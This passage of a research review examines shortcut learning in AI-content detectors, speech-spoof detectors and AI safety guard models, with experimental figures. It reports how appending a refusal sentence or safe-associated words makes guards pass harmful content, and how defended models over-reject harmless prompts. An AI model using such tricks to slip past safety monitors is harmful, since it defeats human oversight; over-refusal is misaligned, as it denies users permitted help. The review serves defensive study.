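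Each feature received a single strength score, and the difference between two scores predicted how strongly the classifier would favour one feature over the other. When the researchers left a pair out and predicted it from the rest, they correctly identified the favoured feature in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. To test lying against emotional tone, the researchers wrote an emotionally flat passage about ocean tides in which every sentence was false. The classifier still classified the passage by its tone, at odds of about 270 to 1.

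For probes, there is a simple explanation. Suppose that feature A shifts the average activation by a vector A and feature B shifts it by a vector B. A probe trained on passages where the two always coincide points roughly along A + B. For a passage that has A but not B, its score, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is proportional to

(A − B) · (A + B) = |A|² − |B|².

A classifier learns the feature with the larger shift, whatever the developers intended. In the study, the size of this shift predicted a feature's strength well for probes. Both features were perfectly predictive in training, so this is another form of availability.

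The shift in average activation was a poorer guide for fine-tuned classifiers. They learned injected strings, such as a single "xq7#Kp2v" in a passage, much better than the small shift would suggest. The author suspects that a fine-tuned model can direct its attention to one informative token, while averaging dilutes that token's effect. An error string in a long page may therefore be a greater risk for a fine-tuned classifier than for an averaging probe. On a bare error page, the string is most of the text, so either could learn it.

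When the prompt described the intended feature, the fine-tuned model usually relied on it more, including in most cases where that feature had been losing to another. The probe barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage. Making the losing feature more blatant flipped 58% of near-ties under fine-tuning, but only one of 663 probe contests.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B strengthened all the safety-related features, harmfulness the most. Naming the intended feature also worked well at this size, even for lying, but probes again responded less to these changes.

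The perfect correlation is the most artificial part of the design. When training also included one of the two mismatched groups, labelled by the intended feature, the classifier got the remaining group right in 69% of cases. Adding that group consistently failed to fix the problem when the gap in strength was large, mostly for safety features such as lying. Researchers disagree about how much balancing a dataset helps in general.

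The scores have other limits. Reversing which values went together sometimes changed which feature won under fine-tuning, for example between sycophancy and hedging. When two features were nearly tied, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label. The ranking only partly held with six correlated features instead of two.

The author rates the work as slightly less rigorous than an interim update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. An automated system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The author's biggest worry is how the passages were generated. The ranking held across other models, almost perfectly for probes and fairly well for fine-tuning,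 so it is unlikely to be an oddity of Qwen3-1.7B.

### How little text is enough

Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because it needs fewer resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, whose rank is the number of independent directions it can use. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an artefact must be present before such a model relies on it. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class, then put the same kind of token into test texts of both classes.

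One date per training text was enough for a model to learn the artefact instead of the concept. When every class 0 training text contained a date at a random position, the model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 test texts to class 0, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without the dates. When the dates were in the class 1 training texts instead, the model assigned 24,488 test texts to class 1.

These figures come from the extreme case where every training text in the class has the token. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, combines this work with later experiments in which only some of those texts have it. Its main measure is accuracy on test texts that have the token in its usual class, minus accuracy on clean texts. A model can rely on the token and still show a small gap, because one that is already 95% accurate on clean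 texts can gain at most five points.

The effect of rank depended on the amount of injected text:

- With light injection, a higher rank often increased the reliance on the token. For HTML tags in film reviews, the gap rose from 0.7 points at rank 1 to 2.8 at rank 64. For dates it fell slightly, from about 4.2 to 3.6, so the pattern is not universal.
- With heavy injection, where half of the examples had extra tokens equal to a tenth of their length, a higher rank reduced the reliance. In the smallest model tested, the gap fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

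Mateos Salles suggests that a model can learn the token with only one direction but needs several to learn the meaning of a text. When the token alone explains most of the labels, extra directions help little. When it explains fewer of them, a higher rank lets the model learn the meaning as well. Mateos Salles offers this as a consistent account, not a proof.

Longer training reduced the gap but did not remove it. With heavy injection at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000, as one would expect if the model learns the artefact first and the concept later. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Under heavy injection, a model with 8 billion parameters had a gap of about one point on film reviews, but a different model with 24 billion had a gap of 12.3 points.

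An image experiment in the thesis shows how much examples without the artefact matter. Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort pictures into ten classes, and added a patch to the pictures of one class. With the patch on 75% of that class, the gap was at most 0.4 points under LoRA, because the model still had to learn what the objects looked like in the pictures without it. With the patch on all of them, the gap was about 10 points, equivalent to losing one whole class in ten, so the model had apparently stopped recognising pictures of that class without the patch. When Mateos Salles trained the full CLIP model to match pictures with captions, the patch had a negligible effect even at 100%.

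### When an artefact is likely to be harmless

A rare artefact usually does little damage. In the image-encoder experiment, a patch on 5% of one class produced no measurable gap, and a different patch for each of the ten classes produced a gap of only 0.1 points. The logistic regression suggests why. If all weights start at zero, the size of the initial gradient on the title's weight is half the difference between the numbers of phishing and benign pages with that title, divided by the total number of pages. This is 0.064 for the Aljofey set and 0.050 for Crawling2024, so the weight initially grows faster in the Aljofey set, where the title is less predictive but more common. A string with the same ratio of phishing to benign pages, but found on a hundredth as many pages, would have a hundredth of the gradient. Rarity may protect text classifiers less, though, since the tests that varied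 coverage did not go below 25%.

A weak association also has little effect. If 5% of phishing pages and 4% of benign pages had a bad title, the odds ratio would be 1.26 and the weight about 0.23. That weight would raise a page's probability of phishing from 50% to 56%, which could change the label of borderline pages only.

An artefact that never occurs in use cannot trigger a false alarm, but its absence can still affect how the classifier labels a page. In the logistic regression, a missing bad title multiplies the odds of phishing by 0.63 in the Aljofey set and 0.78 in Crawling2024. Every live phishing page would get this reduction. It is mild because many phishing pages in the training data had ordinary titles too. The "saved copy" comment had no such exceptions, so its absence decided the label. Even where the reduction is mild, some of the phishing examples are error pages, and most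 of these probably contain nothing that could help a detector learn what phishing looks like.

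## What have detectors of AI-generated and fake content learned by mistake?

Researchers have tested whether detectors of generated text, images and speech depend on suspected artefacts in their training data, and found that several do. They have not run the same test on phishing detectors and error pages.

The genuine and fake examples in these datasets almost always come from different places. Dataset builders collect the genuine ones, such as scientists' abstracts or photographs on the web, from people who made them for other reasons, and generate the fake ones themselves with a program. Most web photographs have been compressed as JPEGs, while builders usually save generated images in a lossless format. A person reading a sentence aloud pauses before the first word, while a speech synthesiser tends to start at once. A chatbot asked for a restaurant review may begin with "Sure! Here is",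 which a diner would be unlikely to write.

### Text: leftover chat phrases

DetectRL, a public benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, contains abstracts, news articles, reviews and stories by people, and texts of the same kinds by four language models. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, read a sample of the machine-written texts and found many phrases that belonged to the chat rather than to the text. They then wrote regular expressions (search patterns) for five kinds of leftover:

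- Refusals, for instance an apology for not writing a fake negative review.
- Prompt-specific phrases, in which the model repeats its instructions or summarises what it did, such as correcting grammar and spelling.
- Openings such as "Here is" or "Sure! Here".
- Domain-specific phrases that name the task, such as "provided article title".
- Assistant phrases, meaning system messages or a marker that opens the assistant's turn. These came mostly from Google's PaLM.

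The patterns matched 20,325 of 56,000 entries, or 36%, but the four models differed enormously.

| Model | Matching texts | Share of its texts | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 98.5% | Openings (13,261) |
| PaLM | 4,252 | 30% | Refusals (1,703) |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,990 | 14% | Openings (1,352) |
| ChatGPT | 287 | 2% | Domain-specific (264) |

"Here is" and similar openings alone occur in 94.7% of the Claude texts. The count includes some ordinary sentences that the domain-specific patterns match by mistake, but those patterns account for only 820 of the matches.

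The refusals are the closest relative of the error pages in phishing data. A builder requests a story, the model declines, and the script saves the refusal as if it were the story. With one prompting method, PaLM refused 396 of 700 creative-writing requests. The label "machine-written" is still correct, but a detector can learn little from such a text except what a refusal looks like. (Guard models can respond to refusal phrases too, as the next section describes.)

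To test whether a detector used the leftovers, Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa, the best detector in the original benchmark, on the Claude part of the data. They then applied SHAP, which estimates how much each token raised or lowered a prediction, to a Claude abstract with a typical opening. The ten most influential tokens included punctuation and tokens from the opening. For a second detector, trained on a cleaned copy of the data, the influence was spread over more varied tokens. This comparison uses only one example text, so it only hints that the first detector relied on the leftovers.

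Their insertion test is much better evidence. They put the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human-written texts. The detector trained on the original data had classified 99.9% of unaltered texts correctly, but with the phrase added it classified only 68 of the 560 (12.1%) as human. The detector trained on cleaned data classified 544 (97.1%) as human, so an odd first sentence does not by itself make human writing look generated.

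A text with that opening probably did come from a chatbot, so the opening was a useful clue for the first detector. But a student who hands in generated work can easily delete the sentence, and a malicious person can add it to someone else's essay, so it predicts the label reliably only when nobody has edited the text.

### Why the contaminated detector still transferred

Dingfelder and Riess also expected that contamination might stop a detector from learning anything more general. They trained one RoBERTa on Claude's original abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on text from other domains and language models. The contaminated detector had an AUC of 0.878, whether or not the test texts still contained the leftover phrases. The cleaned detector scored 0.846 on the original test texts and 0.854 on the cleaned ones. Contamination had not made transfer worse, and the contaminated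 detector's lead of 0.02 to 0.03 may be chance, since they trained only one detector of each kind.

This result is compatible with the insertion test and equally informative. Suppose a detector adds two scores and labels a text as machine-written if the total is positive. Writing style scores +3 for machine text and −3 for human text, and a "Here is" opening adds 5. A machine text without the opening scores 3 and is still labelled correctly, but a human text with the opening scores 2 and is mislabelled as machine-written. Ordinary test sets hardly ever contain a human text with a chatbot's opening, so neither a random held-out test nor a test on new domains will expose the fault.

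The AUC was identical with and without the phrases, which supports this explanation because it means the detector could rank texts well using something else. But the insertion test used a detector trained on all four domains, while the transfer test used one trained only on abstracts, so nobody has shown both behaviours in the same detector.

The detector learned about Claude's style even though only 204 of the Claude texts matched none of the patterns. Gradient starvation would predict that the easy phrase leaves little error for the style to correct, but the style was probably also easy to learn in this benchmark, since the detector trained on cleaned data did well without the phrases. The same contamination could do more damage where the intended concept is harder to learn.

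Dingfelder and Riess did not rerun the full benchmark on the cleaned data, so it remains unclear whether the ranking of published detectors would change.

### Images: file format and size

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a large dataset for detecting generated images. Its real images are photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and are stored as JPEGs. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint marks in the picture. The generated images come from eight generators and are stored as PNGs, a format that discards no detail. They also come in fixed square sizes, with sides of 128 pixels for BigGAN, 256 or 512 for six other generators and 1,024 for Midjourney. The photographs vary in size, but most have sides of roughly 450 to 550 pixels.

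The usual test on GenImage measures cross-generator accuracy. A detector trains on photographs and one generator's output, then must recognise the output of the other generators. ResNet50, a standard image network, is almost perfect on the generator it trained on and often poor on the rest.

Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the test images. Even at JPEG quality 95, where the compression is barely visible, accuracy averaged only 53.9% across all pairs of generators, compared with about 50% for guessing. The detectors were classifying compressed fakes as real. This alone does not prove that they had learned to recognise JPEG files, because compression might also have erased the traces that generators leave.

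To rule that out, the team tested the detector trained on Midjourney images on uncompressed photographs of faces from another collection, FFHQ, which had no generator traces to erase. It correctly classified 80.5% of them as real. After compression at quality 95 the figure rose to 94.8%, and at quality 60 it was 100%. The detector clearly used compression as evidence that an image was real, but it can't have relied on compression alone, or it would have rejected the uncompressed photographs.

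A detector can pick up on an image's original size even if it shrinks every image to the same dimensions, because stronger resizing leaves stronger traces. ResNet50 takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so a 450-pixel photograph loses half its width, while a 256-pixel fake loses an eighth. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the fakes in their training data. A BigGAN detector, for instance, made mistakes mainly on very small photographs. There was no clear trend for Stable Diffusion, whose 512-pixel images are about as large as most of the photographs. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression test, since small and large photographs may differ in other ways.

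### What changed after matching the images

The team then rebuilt the training data so that neither property predicted the label. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. They used the three generators with 512-pixel output and chose photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels. They also took equal numbers of real and generated images for each ImageNet subject. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

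ResNet50's average cross-generator accuracy rose by 11.06 percentage points, from 71.7% to 82.7%. Swin-T, a network with a different design, gained 11.74 points and reached 85.8%. Both networks did better with less than a quarter of the data, which fits the earlier argument that more examples from the same two sources do not remove a shortcut.

Matching the compression alone improved cross-generator accuracy only marginally, although it made the detectors much more robust to compressed test images. Most of the 11 points therefore probably came from the later steps, which matched the sizes, balanced the subjects and changed how the detector cropped its input. A detector that associates 512 pixels with "generated" will be misled by a 128-pixel BigGAN image, whereas the format cue gave the correct answer in every part of GenImage. In support of this reading, accuracy on images from Wukong, a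 generator with the same output size as Stable Diffusion, fell by about 7 points when Stable Diffusion detectors could no longer use size.

Removing the artefact helped transfer in GenImage because image size often pointed to the wrong answer in the new images. It did not help in DetectRL because the leftover phrases were either absent from the new texts or still pointed to the right answer.

GenImage is not unusual. In all six datasets that Grommelt and colleagues compared, the generated images were PNG files and most or all of the real ones had been JPEG-compressed. One dataset also stored its real images as PNG files, but most of them had previously been JPEGs, so checking file extensions would not have revealed the difference in compression.

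### Detectors that need no training

Some newer image detectors skip training on labelled examples and instead compute a score from an existing network. They cannot learn a shortcut from a biased training set, but a biased test set can still distort their results. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested two such methods on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage.

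The first, modelled on a detector called AEROBLADE, passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image closely resembles the original, the image is probably generated. The other, modelled on RIGID, adds a little noise to the image and measures how far it moves in the feature space of a vision network, assuming that real photographs move less. Zhou and Wang ran both on the original files, then again after saving every image as a JPEG of quality 95.

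The correction changed the overall AUC by at most 0.01 for both methods, and the differences between generators remained. At its standard setting, the noise-based method still did worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an AUC of 0.408 before the correction and 0.400 after.

The correction did change a conclusion about robustness, because it halved the apparent benefit of heavy compression for one version of the reconstruction method. When Zhou and Wang heavily compressed the original test images, that version's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs in those files had already been compressed once, so compressing them again harmed them less than it harmed the fakes. After the correction, the AUC rose only from 0.749 to 0.760, and almost all of the rise came from BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images react strangely to compression.

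Other problems in this audit were much bigger than format bias. Replacing the network that compares the original and rebuilt images raised AUC by 0.085, about nine times the effect of correcting for format bias. For BigGAN, resizing the input differently changed AUC by 0.38.

The correction is imperfect because it leaves the photographs JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images once. Grommelt and colleagues had warned that compressing a picture twice does not give the same result as compressing it once, so the two sets may still differ because of how they were compressed. With 100 fakes per generator, small differences between generators also mean little.

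### Speech: the length of silence

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for detecting fake speech. In the 2019 dataset, the real recordings begin and end with longer silences than most of the fakes. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to text-to-speech developers usually trimming silence from their training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. The finished systems then produce speech without those silences.

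Studies in this field report the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a detector misjudges the same share of real and fake recordings. A small network given only the length of the silence before the first word had an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Müller and colleagues tested whether proper detectors used this cue by training one on the original recordings and trimming the silence only from the test recordings. Its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. When they retrained RawNet2, an established detector, on trimmed audio, its error rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. The retraining result is harder to interpret because trimming removes the artefact, which is the length of the silence, but may also remove legitimate evidence. Silence in a real recording contains room noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may imitate badly.

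Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated the effects of training and testing more carefully. They measured a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds for real recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. They then trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech network, with and without silence, and tested each one both ways. These are the equal error rates for one classifier on the fourth layer:

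| Training audio | Test audio with silence | Test audio without silence |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Without silence | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Across all the layers, trimming only the test audio raised the error of classifiers trained with silence by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. The error of classifiers trained without silence changed by at most 4.1 points. The effect was largest for a text-to-speech system. For one voice-conversion system, which makes a recording of one person sound like another, trimming both the training and test audio lowered the error slightly. That makes sense, because voice conversion preserves the pauses of the original recording.

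The results were different on In the Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. A classifier that used only silence did no better than guessing, with an error of 49% to 58%, and the fakes had the longer opening silences. Yet trimming the test audio changed the error of the silence-trained WavLM classifiers by no more than 1.1 points. As with DetectRL, a detector's dependence on an artefact was clear in one test but barely showed in another. Trimming both the training and test audio clearly lowered the error in 11 of 24 configurations, so the repair sometimes helped outside the original dataset.

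The cue is reversed in the video dataset FakeAVCeleb, where *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) finds that clips with fake audio start with a short silence that real clips lack. The paper also cites earlier work in which detectors trained on labelled examples used this silence, while detectors trained without fakes did not.

### What the competition organisers did

For the 2021 competition, the ASVspoof organisers removed the non-speech segments from some test sets and did not tell participants about these sets. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the ten best systems did substantially worse on them, especially on text-to-speech. The organisers concluded that detectors should not use the length of silence as a cue, though they might use its content.

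The organisers also found that the systems failed on real speech from unfamiliar sources. The best system in the deepfake track had an overall error of 15.6%. When the organisers kept only real recordings from the 2019 source, the error fell to 0.55%, even though the fakes still came from every source. When they instead kept only real recordings from a 2018 voice-conversion competition, the error was 23.4%. The share of silence in a recording separated familiar from unfamiliar real speech with an error of only 12% to 14%. The organisers suspect that the systems had partly learned to recognise real speech by its usual amount of silence. If so, the systems could wrongly flag a genuine recording whose silence had been trimmed.

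The next edition had new source recordings from thousands of speakers. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the organisers removed the silence at the start and end of every recording in the evaluation set, but not in the training set. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) found in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* that the silence cue nearly vanishes in the new evaluation data but persists in the training data. Adding the new training recordings to those from 2019 even strengthened the association between silence and label. A detector that relies on silence can therefore score worse on the new evaluation set, but teams that train on the official data will still teach their detectors to rely on it.

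Rubio and colleagues also added four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech in the 2019 test recordings. For one detector, this raised a weighted error measure to between 44 and 67 times its very low starting value. The size of that effect is hard to interpret because the detector processes only about four seconds of audio. Depending on how the software shortened the recordings, padding at the start could have pushed out nearly all the speech, which would make any detector fail.

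Retraining on speech without silence does not fully solve the problem. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that detectors still had difficulty with such speech after training on it. That study also cut the pauses within sentences and joined the remaining pieces, which disturbs the speech more than trimming its ends does.

Other repairs can add artefacts. Some developers create extra fake examples by passing speech through a neural codec, a network that compresses and rebuilds sound. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that detectors trained on these examples associate the codec's traces with fakes, so they may mistake a genuine call for a fake if it has passed through a similar codec.

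In the new ASVspoof 5 training data, real and fake recordings differ in both text and speaker. *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) grouped the recordings by the meaning of the spoken words and found that most groups contained only fakes. Eight text-to-speech systems had generated the same sentences, producing clusters of eight fakes, while the real speakers read other texts. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) found a similar split by speaker identity, sharper than in the 2019 data. These findings describe the dataset and don't show whether any detector has learned to use the differences.

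## Which shortcuts have been found in guard models and probes?

Toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive comments, learned shortcuts before guard models existed. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Because of how people wrote on those pages, the word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) describes biases that came instead from how researchers collected their data. Researchers built one popular set of abusive tweets by searching for words likely to occur alongside abuse, and it contained many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. A classifier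 trained on this set flagged 70% of new tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most about 5% of those tweets were abusive. One author wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the set, so a classifier could find them by recognising that person's style and favourite topics.

### Keywords in prompts

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for similar cues in the training data of guard models. They scored each word w by its local mutual information (LMI) with a label y:

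LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y | w) / p(y)].

The first factor measures how often the word and the label occur together, and the second is positive if the word makes the label more likely than usual. Suppose half of the data is safe. A word with p(w, safe) = 0.01 that appears in safe examples 80% of the time scores 0.01 × ln 1.6 = 0.0047. A word that appears only in safe examples but has p(w, safe) = 0.0001 scores only 0.00007. The measure therefore favours common words, which makes sense because rare artefacts usually have little effect on training.

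In the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model, the five terms most strongly associated with safe prompts are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words such as "Write", "Create" and "Generate" predict the harmful label. Language models wrote many of these prompts and tended to phrase safe ones as questions and harmful ones as commands.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more obvious shortcut, alarming vocabulary, by adding safe prompts that look dangerous, for instance because they use a violent word figuratively. These prompts should make such vocabulary less predictive, but they do nothing about the difference between questions and commands.

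To test whether guards used the keywords, Tasawong and colleagues strung together up to 100 of the words most associated with harm. These strings contain no request, so a guard should let them through. WildGuard and another open guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of them as the number of words grew. Random words did not have the same effect. The team also added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then missed 135 of them and WildGuard 20, up from about 40 and 5, judging by their recall on the unaltered prompts. The added words therefore changed the verdict on roughly 14% of the prompts for NemoGuard and 2% for WildGuard.

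They then compared WildGuard's performance on six public test sets with the words in each set's safe prompts. The first two columns of numbers show the average share of a safe prompt's words that appear in each keyword list.

| Dataset | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
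| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

WildGuard's precision is highest on XSTest, the only set whose safe prompts have about the same mix of keywords as the training data. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard wrongly rejects safe prompts when their wording differs from its training data. The rest of the table supports this less well. From OR-Bench down to JailbreakBench, words associated with safe prompts become rarer, yet precision rises from 39.9% to 68.8%. Precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts in each set, and OR-Bench may be difficult for guards in general, since four of the five others in the comparison had a precision below 53% on it.

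### Reducing the reliance on keywords

Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it, using a method called counterfactual inference. The guard scores each prompt twice, once as written and once with the words shuffled. Shuffling destroys the sentence but keeps the keywords, so the second score estimates their effect. The method subtracts part of it:

corrected score = f(prompt) − α × λ × f(shuffled prompt),

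where α sets the strength of the correction and λ depends on the proportion of keywords. With α = 1 and a correction for harmful-associated words, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words did the reverse, raising recall to 95.0% and lowering precision to 65.1%. The best F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 80.8%, compared with 79.6% for the uncorrected guard.

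Raising a guard's threshold also trades recall for precision, so such a small gain is weak evidence that the method removed a shortcut. The method may also remove legitimate evidence, because a shuffled request for a weapon still names the weapon.

Dixon and colleagues changed the training data instead. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the over-represented identity terms. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they balanced the classes separately at each length. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by putting different identity terms into the same templates. The differences in false positive rate between terms shrank by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink the differences, so the improvement did not come from the extra data alone.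 This method required the team to list the affected words first.

*HaloGuard 1.0* extends this approach to all of its harm categories. It pairs harmful prompts with generated harmless ones on the same topic, which keep the alarming vocabulary where possible but give the request a legitimate purpose. The purpose comes from a fixed list of nine, including legal, historical and journalistic purposes. If harmful prompts are seldom framed this way, the classifier could learn the framing as a new cue for "harmless".

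Keywords also affect defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model processes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested defended models and prompt guards on harmless inputs containing words typical of attacks, and found that some rejected these inputs more often. The defended models also became less likely to answer questions that came later in a prompt, even when every question was harmless, apparently because they had learned to use position as a shortcut.

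### Refusals in responses

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two training datasets for guards that check responses. These are their counts for responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
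| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A logistic regression with refusal as its only feature would give refusal an infinite weight on WildGuardMix and a weight of about 7.1 on GR-Train. The corresponding weight for an error title in Crawling2024 was 2.6.

The labels may well be correct, since a response that only refuses does no harm. But a response can contain a refusal and still give the harmful answer. The refusal phrase is then a spurious feature, and the training data has few or no examples that would train a guard to ignore it.

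Feng and colleagues trace the imbalance to a common way of building such datasets. Models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, write the unharmful responses, and models without it write the harmful ones. For WildGuardMix, the instructions also mattered. Rao and colleagues sent their synthetic prompts to a mixed group of models and told them either to refuse or to comply. They used GPT-4 to check the responses and reassigned those that did not match the intended label. They also had GPT-4 write extra responses of kinds that had confused an early classifier, mostly compliant answers with warnings or caveats. None of these steps was designed to produce harmful responses that begin with a refusal.

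Feng and colleagues tested whether nine guards had learned the shortcut by adding a one-sentence refusal to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. This is a cleaner test than adding dozens of keywords, which can change what a prompt means. They tried three refusals and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals. One introduced the requested information, another mentioned safety considerations, and the third stated that Paris is the capital of France.

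| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
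| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The percentages are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard-7B originally caught 67% of them, and the refusal sentences made it miss more than half of those. The control sentences had almost no effect on it. For Qwen3Guard-8B, refusals and controls differ by only about two percentage points, so most of its changed verdicts may reflect sensitivity to any added sentence.

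The more completely a sentence expressed a refusal, the more often it changed WildGuard-7B's verdicts. A fragment with no refusal changed none, a cut-off refusal changed about 5%, and the full sentence changed 21%. The guard therefore seems to have learned something about refusing in general, not just a particular word. The effect persisted when the sentence came later in the response, although the reported controls cover only the beginning of the response.

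WildGuard also labels each response as a refusal or as compliance. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harmfulness verdict, the model switched this second label to "refusal" only 62% of the time, and Qwen3Guard-8B did so only 19% of the time. Mistaking the whole response for a refusal therefore does not explain every failure.

In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard was more vulnerable by 6 to 7.5 percentage points, averaged over two test sets and three positions in the response. These are only three pairs, and larger guards did not reliably do better in the earlier experiments with inserted tokens.

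### Does the training data explain the difference?

Refusals affected the two guards trained on Aegis2 data hardly more than the controls did. These guards caught 71% and 65% of the unaltered harmful responses, about as many as WildGuard-7B, so their low failure rates are not a result of detecting fewer harmful responses to begin with.

Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses in which a language model does more than refuse, such as offering other help, explaining the danger or redirecting the conversation. These could weaken the shortcut even without any examples of harmful refusals. If many unharmful responses contain no plain refusal, a guard has to learn something about their content to tell them apart from harmful compliance.

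But the comparison is correlational, because the guards differ in their base models and training methods as well as their data. Feng and colleagues say only that the results are "consistent with" the imbalance. A direct test would be to train the same model on WildGuardMix with and without the extra kinds of response.

### Disabling the components behind the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from trained guards. Their method freezes the guard's weights and learns an on-off switch for each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each neuron, which processes each token's information separately. The switches divide these components into two groups. One group has to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts on its own, while the other has to reproduce its mistakes on responses with an added refusal. They then permanently disable the group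 that produces the mistakes, which contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. For most guards, the method used 300 examples of the shortcut and 150 ordinary ones.

They applied the method to seven guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis2 data. The average failure rate for refusals at the start of a response fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuard's test set and from 17.00% to 4.00% on BeaverTails, which had not been used to choose the components. The repair also reduced average failures for refusals later in the response, although the examples had contained refusals only at the start. On unaltered responses from WildGuard's test set, the average F1 for harmfulness fell by only 0.3 points, and the guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

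These averages do not show that some guards lost precision. The failure rate of LlamaGuard3-1B fell from 18.09% to 0.35%, but its published F1 and recall imply that its precision on unaltered responses fell from about 70% to 56%. This guard now labels more responses as harmful overall, which would reduce its failures on refusals even if it still used the shortcut. The result for WildGuard-7B is more convincing because its failure rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, while its precision fell only from about 87% to 81%. GuardReasoner-1B still failed on 11.70% of harmful responses after the repair.

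In WildGuard-7B, disabling only attention heads left a failure rate of 16.01%. Disabling only neurons removed the failures completely, but F1 fell from 75.85% to 41.56%. Disabling a combination of the two worked best, so the shortcut does not appear to be confined to one kind of component.

### Probes for malicious prompts

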